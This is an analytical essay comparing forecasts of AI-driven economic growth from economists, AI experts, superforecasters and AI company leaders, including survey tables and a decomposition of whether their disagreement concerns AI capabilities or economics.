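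That is not necessarily a forecast of explosive growth. The Industrial Revolution took generations, and another increase of the same size in the growth rate would bring it only somewhat above 4% a year. A transformation can also be larger in its effects on jobs or the distribution of income. The clearest reason not to read too much into the phrase is that Acemoglu signed, though he estimates that AI will have only a tiny effect over ten years.

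### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, AI forecasters who worked at the research group Epoch AI, wrote their review with a grant from Open Philanthropy. They think that if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, world output is about as likely as not to grow by more than 30% in some year of this century, and they consider odds below 20% unreasonably low. They report that Davidson had earlier given a tentative 30% probability, under a similar condition.

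They reached their estimate by going through nine objections and judging how likely each one is to prevent an explosion.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents an explosion | A main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Control would have to be global and last decades; England's bans on exporting machinery failed |
| Land, energy or slow construction limits output | Unlikely | China has grown by about 15% in a single year, and 30% is only double that |
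| Automation takes a long time | Unlikely | The gap between the first large effects and full automation is at most 30 to 40 years |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Counting free online content would have added only 0.03 points a year to US growth |
| Research gets much harder | Very unlikely | Cheap AI workers could cause an explosion without new technology |
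| People prefer human-made goods and services | Very unlikely | Output could still rise about eightfold if a quarter of tasks stayed human |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | No earlier technology let people invest in more labour |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | People use about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth |

Even if each of nine objections is unlikely to succeed, it can be likely that at least one will. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "very unlikely" means 5%. If the objections were independent, the chance that all nine fail would be about 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they aren't independent. If large numbers of very capable AI systems turn out to be good at solving problems, they would find ways around several bottlenecks at once, which raises the chance that every objection fails. So even odds are a reasonable summary of their ratings.

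The ratings depend heavily on speed. Erdil and Besiroglu twice consider a case in which people keep a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution is one third. When discussing unreliable AI, they grant that these values could quite plausibly prevent explosive growth. When discussing people's preference for human work, they find that output could still rise eightfold, which would be explosive growth if it happened in less than a decade. Both statements can be true, because an eightfold rise means growth of 30% a year if it takes eight years and 11% a year if it takes twenty.

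The same is true of their reply to the argument that automation will be slow. They note that a ten-thousandfold rise in world output spread evenly over 80 years would not be explosive, since growth would be about 12% a year. Over 40 years, their upper limit for the delay, it would be about 26% a year, still short of their 30% threshold unless the growth is concentrated near the end. They expect it to be, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. But anyone who thinks firms, regulators and builders will take 40 years to put full automation to use can accept most of the review and still doubt that growth will reach 30%.

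They also state their odds in two ways that don't quite agree. In the introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation *and* explosive growth will both happen this century. In the discussion, they give about even odds of explosive growth *if* near-complete automation happens. Both estimates can be right only if they are nearly certain that the automation will happen. They argue for the second version and, in a footnote, leave the case for automation itself to other work.

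### Where Clancy and Besiroglu part

Besiroglu defended explosive growth in a written debate with Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes Clancy's objection. Income per person grew by about 2% a year over the twentieth century, so a decade of 20% growth would require about 90 years of technological progress, enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. Clancy wasn't sure that economists' growth models could extrapolate so far beyond historical experience.

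The comparison assumes that growth has to come from new technology, but in the accumulation argument it doesn't. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times over without any new inventions, as long as resources allowed it. They concede that worries like Clancy's have some merit, since making the same number of people six times as rich is harder than having six times as many people. They also think explosive growth would be significantly more difficult if AI couldn't speed up research.

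Both sides see extrapolation as a problem, since nobody has tested the models at anything like these growth rates. Clancy treats this as a reason to doubt the prediction. Erdil and Besiroglu list it as a reason not to be confident, but they argue that nearly every standard model gives an explosion a substantial chance if machines can replace labour. They think this should move our expectations a long way from the historical record, even if no single model deserves much trust.

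Clancy's caution is a good reason to reject high odds of explosive growth, but a weaker reason to put the odds near zero. If the models are worthless, only the historical record is left, and fifteen decades without an explosion can't rule out one in the next seven. Laplace's rule, which gave about 6% for a single decade, gives about 30% for seven. As noted before, the rule tends to overestimate, so 30% shouldn't be taken as the true figure. But to justify a figure like 1%, an economist needs more than distrust of models. They need a positive reason to think that AI will resemble electricity, and weak links are the best one available.

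### How small the group is

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that economists, "with a few notable exceptions", don't anticipate AGI. They offer no count, and the surveyed economists did give some weight to very rapid progress. But the literature on explosive growth comes from few people. Jones and Tonetti list seven works that highlight the possibility of a growth explosion from automating the production of goods and ideas. Korinek co-wrote three of them, Davidson wrote a fourth, and two came from Epoch AI. The seventh is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

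Surveys suggest that very few economists consider explosive growth a real possibility. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 2.5%, and their pooled probability of growth above 10% was 0.9%.

The surveys could under-count this group, mostly because their questions to economists stopped at 2049. Erdil and Besiroglu's odds cover the period to 2100, and Hanson's 1998 model put the jump around 2150. Someone who fully believed the slower version of Jones's model, in which any explosion is about 75 years away, would have given an answer very close to the survey median.

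Karger and colleagues group AI company staff separately from economists, so their figures for economists could exclude an economist who takes AI seriously enough to join a lab. The headline forecast is based on 64 economists, so including a few such people would noticeably change the upper end, though not the median.

More economists see an explosion as possible than write papers about it. Assuming rapid AI progress, about a quarter of those surveyed put at least a one-in-ten chance on growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s. Their view is close to how Jones talks about the next 25 years. Erdil and Besiroglu go much further and think a reasonable person could hardly give less than a 20% chance of 30% growth, though they allow the whole century for it and assume AI that can do nearly everything.

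## What AI researchers and AI companies forecast

People who work on AI expect it to raise growth more than economists do, though most of them don't forecast explosive growth either. Karger and colleagues asked both groups the same questions, and in February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the growth questions with LEAP's larger panel, so the two groups' forecasts are directly comparable.

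### The same questions, different respondents

Of the 52 "AI experts" in the Karger survey, 27 held research and engineering jobs at companies that develop or apply the most advanced AI models. The other 25 were policy researchers at American think tanks, research institutes and bodies close to government, who studied AI but did not build it.

LEAP's "AI experts" again combine industry and policy people, while computer scientists form a separate group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), on an earlier round, lists 57 industry professionals and 97 think-tank researchers, so policy researchers probably made up most of the 126 AI experts who answered in February. Staff of the leading labs are a small minority, since only 20 of the 76 industry respondents in LEAP's first three rounds worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

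Each cell below gives a group's median forecast of annual US growth in 2045–2049, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Karger survey, overall | Karger survey, rapid scenario | LEAP, overall | LEAP, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) | 3.0% (2.2–3.4) | 4.0% (3.1–5.6) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (2.2–3.1) | 4.0% (2.6–5.0) | 2.5% (2.1–3.0) | 3.4% (2.5–5.1) |
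| General public | 3.0% (2.0–4.0) | 4.5% (3.1–7.0) | 3.0% (2.2–4.2) | 5.0% (3.5–7.8) |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | not surveyed | 3.0% (2.2–5.0) | 5.5% (3.8–10.0) |
| AI experts | 3.0% (2.1–5.5) | 5.3% (3.1–10.0) | 3.0% (2.5–5.0) | 6.0% (3.7–11.1) |

When forecasters weigh every possible future, the groups' median growth forecasts are all within half a percentage point of one another. But in the Karger survey, a quarter of the AI experts gave an overall forecast of 5.5% or more, while a quarter of the economists gave one of 3.0% or more.

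For a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the AI experts' median growth forecast is about two percentage points above the economists' in both surveys. At 5.3% a year, the economy would double in 13 years instead of 20. In the same scenario, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of at least 10% in the Karger survey and at least 11.1% in LEAP. A quarter of LEAP's computer scientists also forecast at least 10%. All of these forecasts meet the lower threshold for explosive growth.

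The AI experts also disagree with one another far more than economists do. In the Karger survey, the middle half of their answers spans 7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for economists, and a quarter expect 3.1% or less. Their median of 5.3% is uncertain because it rests on only 47 usable answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 7.0%. LEAP's larger group gave a similar median, which makes it much less likely that the gap with economists is due to who happened to reply.

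The superforecasters forecast slightly higher growth than the economists in one survey and slightly lower growth in the other, so the two groups' forecasts are hard to tell apart. The general public forecast faster growth than either group in the rapid scenario, so people can forecast high growth without special knowledge of AI. People who know little economics may feel less bound by the historical growth rate of 2%.

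In the Karger survey, AI experts forecast more growth than economists in every scenario, with medians of 2.6% against 2.0% for slow AI progress and 4.0% against 2.8% for moderate progress. In LEAP, the two groups differed clearly only in the rapid scenario. Both gave 2.5% for slow progress and nearly the same figure for moderate progress.

The AI experts thought rapid progress slightly more likely than the economists did. In the Karger survey, they gave it an average probability of 16%, against the economists' 14%. The LEAP medians were 23% for AI experts and 20% for economists. The computer scientists, who know the technology best, were the most doubtful at 15%, but they still expected much faster growth from rapid progress than the economists did.

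If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median computer scientist expects growth of 5.0% a year in 2025–2029, compared with 3.0% for the median economist. A quarter of the computer scientists forecast 9.3% or more. If growth in 2025 was about 2%, averaging 9.3% would require growth of roughly 11% a year from 2026 to 2029.

### The chance of an explosion

In the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks, the typical AI expert's 90th-percentile forecast for annual growth in 2045–2049 was 9.3% in the Karger survey and 10.1% in LEAP. The typical computer scientist's was 9.8%. Typical members of both groups therefore see roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth near 10% or higher, while the typical economist sees the same chance of growth of about 7% or higher.

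In Karger and colleagues' pooled distribution, the AI experts' average probability of growth above 10% in that scenario is 10.4%, about double the economists' 5.0%. The experts' individual answers imply a higher average. A quarter of them gave a median growth forecast of 10% or more, meaning they saw at least even odds of growth that high, and their answers alone would add about 12 percentage points to the average. The pooled distribution leaves out two of the 47 experts, which may explain part of the difference.

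The same problem affects the overall forecast, where the pooled probability for AI experts is 1.4%. A quarter of them put their overall 90th percentile at 10% growth or higher, so the average probability should be at least 2.5%. By either figure, the AI experts as a group give 10% growth by the late 2040s a chance of a few per cent, which is somewhat higher than the economists' estimate but far below 50%.

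Even in the rapid scenario, which assumes that machines already outdo people at most tasks, three quarters of the AI experts in the Karger survey put their 90th percentile for annual growth at 15.9% or lower. This implies that they give 30% growth a chance of less than one in ten. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of even odds, which covers the whole century and assumes nearly complete automation, looks unusual even among people who work on AI.

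In the rapid scenario, AI experts and economists have the same median forecast for technical progress, TFP growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. If the AI experts' forecasts are consistent, their higher output growth must come from something else, most likely a larger stock of machines. Under the standard growth formula, TFP growth of 2.5% supports output growth of about 3.8% when capital earns a third of income, and 5.3% when it earns a little over half. The AI experts' forecasts would fit an economy in which machines do much more of the work. But the forecasts may not be consistent, because some respondents answered only one of the questions on TFP and output growth, and others may never have compared their answers.

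In LEAP's rapid scenario, computer scientists also expect lower labour force participation than economists do. The median computer scientist expects 50% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 55% for the median economist, and a quarter of the computer scientists expect 30% or fewer.

### Growth forecasts from the summer of 2026

The newest forecasts come from a LEAP round that ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median expert forecast of 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The experts are all of LEAP's specialists, including economists.

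In February the same mix of experts gave a median of 5.0% for the United States in 2045–2049, with a 90th percentile of 8.6%. The questions differ, since one covers a single country over five years and the other a group of countries in 2050. Still, the central forecast seems not to have changed over four months of rapid AI progress, though the upper end may have risen slightly.

The panel expects poorer countries to gain less. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects emerging and developing economies to grow by about 6% in 2050, compared with 4.4% in 2025 and nearly 6% a year in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that AI would close off the usual route to prosperity, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs into factories, and that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

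### Older surveys of AI researchers

Before LEAP, the main evidence on what AI researchers think came from large surveys about technology rather than GDP. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at the leading AI venues. The median respondent expected AI to outperform people at all tasks by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

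The researchers gave much later dates when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks. They gave a 10% chance that every human occupation would be fully automatable by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later than their 50% date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that outdoes people at every task should be able to do every job, and the difference in wording evidently moved the dates by decades. The gap matters for growth because the weak-link argument depends on the last few jobs that machines can't do, and the question about occupations probably brings those jobs to mind more readily.

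*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey in the series that asked directly about explosive technological progress. Respondents estimated the chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically after machines could outdo people at every task. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. Most researchers thus expected a large acceleration eventually, but not a sudden one.

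Half of the same respondents thought it unlikely or quite unlikely that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an accelerating pace, is broadly correct. Another 21% thought the odds were about even, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely.

The 80% figure is about the pace of technological progress, which is different from GDP growth, so it is not a forecast of explosive economic growth. "Dramatically" also has no number attached. TFP growth of 1.33% a year now supports 2% growth in income per person, so doubling the pace of technical progress would eventually raise that growth to 4%, and multiplying it by ten would raise it to 20%. A researcher could reasonably call either of these dramatic. New technology also has to spread before it raises output, and weak links may then limit how much it adds.

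Some of the largest benefits of technology hardly enter GDP. Ten more years of retirement, for example, add a great deal to a person's welfare but little to measured output. LEAP's median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years if AI progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow, and expects deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall to about 500,000 a year by 2050 instead of 1.65 million.

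The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much American chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert estimated about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. The $1,500 figure equals $18,000 a year, roughly a fifth of US GDP per person. GDP would include only what users pay for AI, which is far less for most of them. Respondents noted that a few heavy users with very high valuations pull up the average.

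### When AI experts expect AGI

The expected timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI) helps to explain why AI experts can expect a great deal from AI and still forecast only 3% growth overall. In April and May 2026, LEAP panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

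The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The growth surveys stop at 2049, about when the typical expert expects AGI if it arrives this century, so they don't show how fast the same people expect the economy to grow afterwards.

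This definition is also weaker than the one in the growth models. It leaves out physical work and includes machines that cost five times as much as a worker, which few employers would buy. AI could therefore meet LEAP's definition of AGI for some time before it changed the growth rate much.

LEAP panellists also rated AI on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Together, the last two imply about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

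Those ratings are hard to reconcile with a 2.5% or 3% growth forecast, unless the panellists think that AI's importance will show up mainly outside GDP or after 2050. A comparison to electricity is consistent with such a forecast, because growth stayed at about 2% as electricity spread. A median forecast also may not reflect a one-in-three chance of something enormous, just as it may not reflect a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth.

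### What company leaders have said

The heads of the AI companies predict much faster change than any of these panels expects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced LEAP, notes that lab leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average LEAP expert at the time gave a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would best describe 2030 and a 28% chance that AI would hardly improve.

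Company leaders seldom attach a growth rate to these predictions. Murphy and colleagues quote one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of a "dream scenario" in which the developing world grows 20% a year. Amodei called it "perhaps a goal to aim for", so it is a hope rather than a forecast. Poorer countries have room to catch up, but 20% would be about double China's rate during its long boom.

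LEAP's experts expect nearly the opposite, that rapid AI progress would speed up growth mostly in rich countries. They see only a one-in-ten chance that emerging and developing economies will grow by 11% or more in 2050. Amodei's hope depends on poorer countries getting access to AI and using it well, while the panel's pessimists think AI could take away the cheap labour advantage those countries have relied on.

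Other leaders describe effects that would normally accompany very fast growth, but don't give a growth figure. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects whole classes of jobs to disappear while society becomes wealthier than ever. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI may one day help to cure all disease. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In growth models, mass replacement of workers and explosive growth tend to occur together, but a company leader who predicts job losses isn't necessarily predicting 30% growth. Even Anthropic's research institute, which published the growth scenarios described earlier, didn't assign them probabilities.

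These leaders have a commercial interest in high expectations. Their companies raise very large sums from investors, who will pay more if they expect the economy to double every few years. That interest doesn't explain all their statements, since warning of 20% unemployment invites regulation and frightens customers. It may also influence chief executives more than their staff. In LEAP's first three rounds, which asked about AI's abilities and adoption, industry professionals gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists, economists and policy researchers.

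The leaders' record on dates is poor so far. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as missed. The missed predictions include Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true in 2025.

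The website picked these five predictions because they were attention-grabbing, so they are not a fair sample, and a prediction that misses its date can still be nearly right. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic. Amodei was wrong about the year and about code in general, but his prediction now looks much closer to the truth than a forecast of no change.

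### Who has underestimated AI

The expert panels have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

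| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters much more so. The pattern continued in LEAP, where the median expert forecast in late 2025 that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the round closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The test has only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and a commenter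 on the post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them.

Another forecast looked too low within weeks. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of expert work, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. When the April 2026 round opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of just over three hours.

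In the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of the most important open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. That also looks too low now that djbinder has counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during the wave of AI results described earlier.

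Forecasters have raised their expectations for AI, and superforecasters have raised theirs the most. Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.2 levels among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times. Superforecasters now expect some milestones earlier than experts do. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts, and their median date for AGI is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. As of February 2026, however, superforecasters had not raised their growth forecasts to match, and their median growth forecast for the rapid scenario was the lowest of any group in LEAP.

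A poor record on AI benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean a poor growth forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who underestimated AI were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that devices would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 or $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Those technologies depend on building and installing physical equipment, which is also the part of an AI boom that economists expect to be slow.

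Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned quantities that move slowly. The US growth rate has changed slowly for 150 years. The rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks, though, and the question is whether AI will make GDP change more like benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risks, so the early scores don't show whose long-term views are more reliable. In 2030 the institute will score questions more directly related to the economy, including labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services.

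## Whether the two sides disagree about AI or about economics

An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth and a technologist who forecasts 15% may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or they may expect the same AI and disagree about how much it would add to output. Better models would eventually settle the first disagreement, but the second, about how economies absorb technology, could go on for decades after the models arrive.

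In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues quote that sentence, but their survey led them to nearly the opposite conclusion.

### Cunningham's list of forecasts

Cunningham (2025) summarises the assumptions behind 14 estimates in a longer draft of the list, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. These include the forecasts described earlier, a 2023 estimate by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, and a 2025 estimate for Europe by IMF staff. The table shows six of them.

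| Estimate | Points added to annual growth | What AI can do in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | Do or help with 20% of tasks, of which firms profitably automate 23% |
| IMF staff, for Europe (2025) | 0.2 | Much the same, adapted to European countries |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Office tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and no outdoor or physical jobs |
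| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Make cognitive workers 30% more productive and speed up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | All human work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) | 30 | Most tasks within two decades, as computing power grows |

Economists who assume more capable AI estimate more growth. Cunningham's explanation is that many economists treat AI as a one-time shock, which can raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. The IMF staff come close to acknowledging this, since they look only five years ahead because their method doesn't capture long-term transformation. O'Neill and colleagues read the literature the same way, and add that the low estimates consider only recent models.

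Korinek's two entries are the best evidence in the list for Cunningham's view. Korinek co-wrote both the 2.8-point and the 18-point estimates, a year apart, and they differ mainly in what they assume the machines can do.

But the list compares assumptions, and people don't necessarily believe what they assume in a model. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. The list also has no figure from Acemoglu for an economy in which machines can do everything. The figures measure different things too. Acemoglu's is for TFP and Goldman's is for labour productivity, while 18% and 30% are total growth rates, not additions to growth.

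Economists who assume the same AI capabilities can also reach very different answers. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is roughly ten times Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces this gap to different inputs in the same formula, some of which are about firms.

The models of very fast growth also depend on economic assumptions. Potlogea and Ho report that in GATE, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, infinitely productive machines in a third of the economy raise output only once, by about 19%. The comparison isn't exact, because GATE also includes the investment that AI attracts, but the two models predict very different growth with AI doing roughly the same share of work. Potlogea and Ho say that the timing of the acceleration depends on how strongly tasks bottleneck one another.

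### How Karger and colleagues split the disagreement

Karger and colleagues could test Cunningham's claim more directly because they had asked the same people about the same AI scenarios. Their method can be pictured as a lottery with three draws. The first picks a scenario, with rapid AI progress coming up as often as the economists expect on average. The second picks an economist, and the third picks a growth rate from the range that economist gave for that scenario. Over many repetitions, the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the growth rates vary.

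The variance has four sources. Each economist is unsure what growth would be even with a given level of AI. Economists also expect different growth from the same AI, which Karger and colleagues count as disagreement about economics. Each economist is unsure which scenario will come. Finally, economists disagree about how likely each scenario is, which is the disagreement about AI that Cunningham had in mind.

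The researchers had full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario. They then worked out what each person must believe about that scenario, given their other answers.

The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. A's average forecast is then 4.4% and B's is about 2.8%.

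A and B disagree mostly about AI. If B adopted A's 40% and kept the same growth figures, B's average would rise to 3.8%, which closes two thirds of the gap. If B instead adopted A's growth figures and kept the 10%, B's average would fall slightly, to 2.6%. In the decomposition, too, disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about economics for 3%. Another 78% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

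The real answers look nothing like the example. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Annual growth | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about growth in a scenario | Own uncertainty about which scenario | Disagreement about which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecasters A and B | 7.8% | 3.1% | 78% | 11% |
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
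| Economists, 2045–2049 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

Among economists forecasting growth for 2025–2029, disagreement about economics is about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI. The same pattern holds for the late 2040s, for AI experts, and for the other outcomes in the survey. It is clearest for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where differences in what economists expect under the same scenario account for 40% of the variance.

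However, nearly four fifths of the variance in the economists' rows comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario, not from disagreement. A recession could easily move a five-year average by a point whatever AI did, and some economists are unsure what AI would do. In the economists' July statement, Brynjolfsson said that "AI capabilities are advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

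### How well the finding holds up

The economists gave the scenarios widely varying probabilities, so the 0.3% doesn't mean that they agree about AI. Their disagreement has little effect on the growth forecasts because they expect growth in the rapid scenario to be only about one percentage point higher than otherwise.

In the decomposition, the disagreement about AI equals the variance of the probabilities multiplied by the square of that growth gap. If the economists expected a gap of ten points, the same differences of opinion about AI would count for about a hundred times as much and would outweigh their disagreement about economics. So the result depends on an economic opinion most of them share, that very capable AI would not speed up growth much. That supports Karger and colleagues' conclusion, though less directly than the percentages suggest.

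Combining the slow and moderate scenarios is a more serious problem. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, and the method counts a dispute over whether progress will be slow or moderate as a dispute about economics. Of the 16.1%, 10.5 points come from the combined scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. The part of the 10.5 points wrongly counted as economics is probably small, about one point by a rough calculation, because the economists' median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart.

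Karger and colleagues discuss another weakness. The rapid scenario bundles many abilities together and has no upper limit, so two people who accept it may picture different machines. Their growth forecasts will then differ because they expect different AI, but the method will again attribute the difference to economics. The researchers acknowledge that this would weaken the contrast with Cunningham.

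They reply that the effect was probably limited, because respondents who departed from the scenarios' wording mostly did so in the same direction. This reply is more convincing about the mix of abilities than about the missing upper limit, because people seldom write down how far beyond a threshold they imagine AI to be.

If the researchers are wrong and all 5.6 points from the rapid scenario reflect different pictures of AI, disagreement about AI accounts for roughly 7% of the variance, against 9.5% for economics. The 7% also includes the misplaced point from the combined scenario and the original 0.3. Different pictures of slow and moderate progress might narrow the gap further. Economics would probably still account for more of the variance, but fifty to one greatly overstates the difference.

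The researchers also capped growth at 10%, counting any part of a person's range above 10% as exactly 10%, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes most of the difference between a forecaster who expects 10% growth and one who expects 30%, which is the difference at issue in a debate about explosive growth. Without the cap, if one economist in 64 forecast 30% for the rapid scenario, that forecast would add about four times as much disagreement about economics as the whole sample now shows, while disagreement about AI would only double from its tiny level. Lifting the cap would therefore tend to strengthen the paper's conclusion, unless that economist was picturing much more powerful AI than the others.

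Finally, the method can't handle everyone's answers. If someone gives rapid progress a high probability and expects high growth from it, but gives a narrow range for overall growth, no combined slow-or-moderate scenario can reconcile their answers. The researchers dropped these cases, which made up 7% of the economists and 22% of the AI experts for growth in 2025–2029. The AI experts' rows may therefore leave out some of the people for whom beliefs about AI matter most.

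### The gap between economists and AI companies

The decomposition mainly explains disagreement among economists and among AI experts, whereas Cunningham was explaining the gap between the two camps.

Karger and colleagues partly address this gap by pooling economists with AI experts, and they find the same pattern. For 2025–2029, disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounts for 15.5% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.4%.

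A simpler check is to swap the two groups' answers. The economists' own probabilities and median growth forecasts give a weighted average growth rate of about 2.6% for 2045–2049. Replacing their 14% probability of rapid progress with the AI experts' 16% raises this by only 0.02 percentage points. Keeping their probabilities but using the AI experts' growth forecasts raises it to 3.6%. The gap between the economists and the AI experts who took the survey therefore comes almost entirely from different views of what AI would do to the economy.

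The heads of AI companies are much further from the typical economist's forecast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI could push growth to roughly 10–15% a year. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) gives his range as 10–20%. If a typical economist became certain that rapid AI progress was coming, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%, only about an eighth of the way to 10%.

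The rest of the gap could come from disagreement about economics or from a belief in AI well beyond the rapid scenario, such as systems that keep improving themselves. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs in the industry, so their survey can't show which explanation applies to Amodei.

Cunningham's explanation doesn't apply to Moll and Imas, who are "extremely bullish" on AI and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. They still call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, because they expect AI to affect output with long and variable lags. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Two economists don't represent the profession, but they show that someone can accept the technologists' view of AI and reject their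 view of growth.

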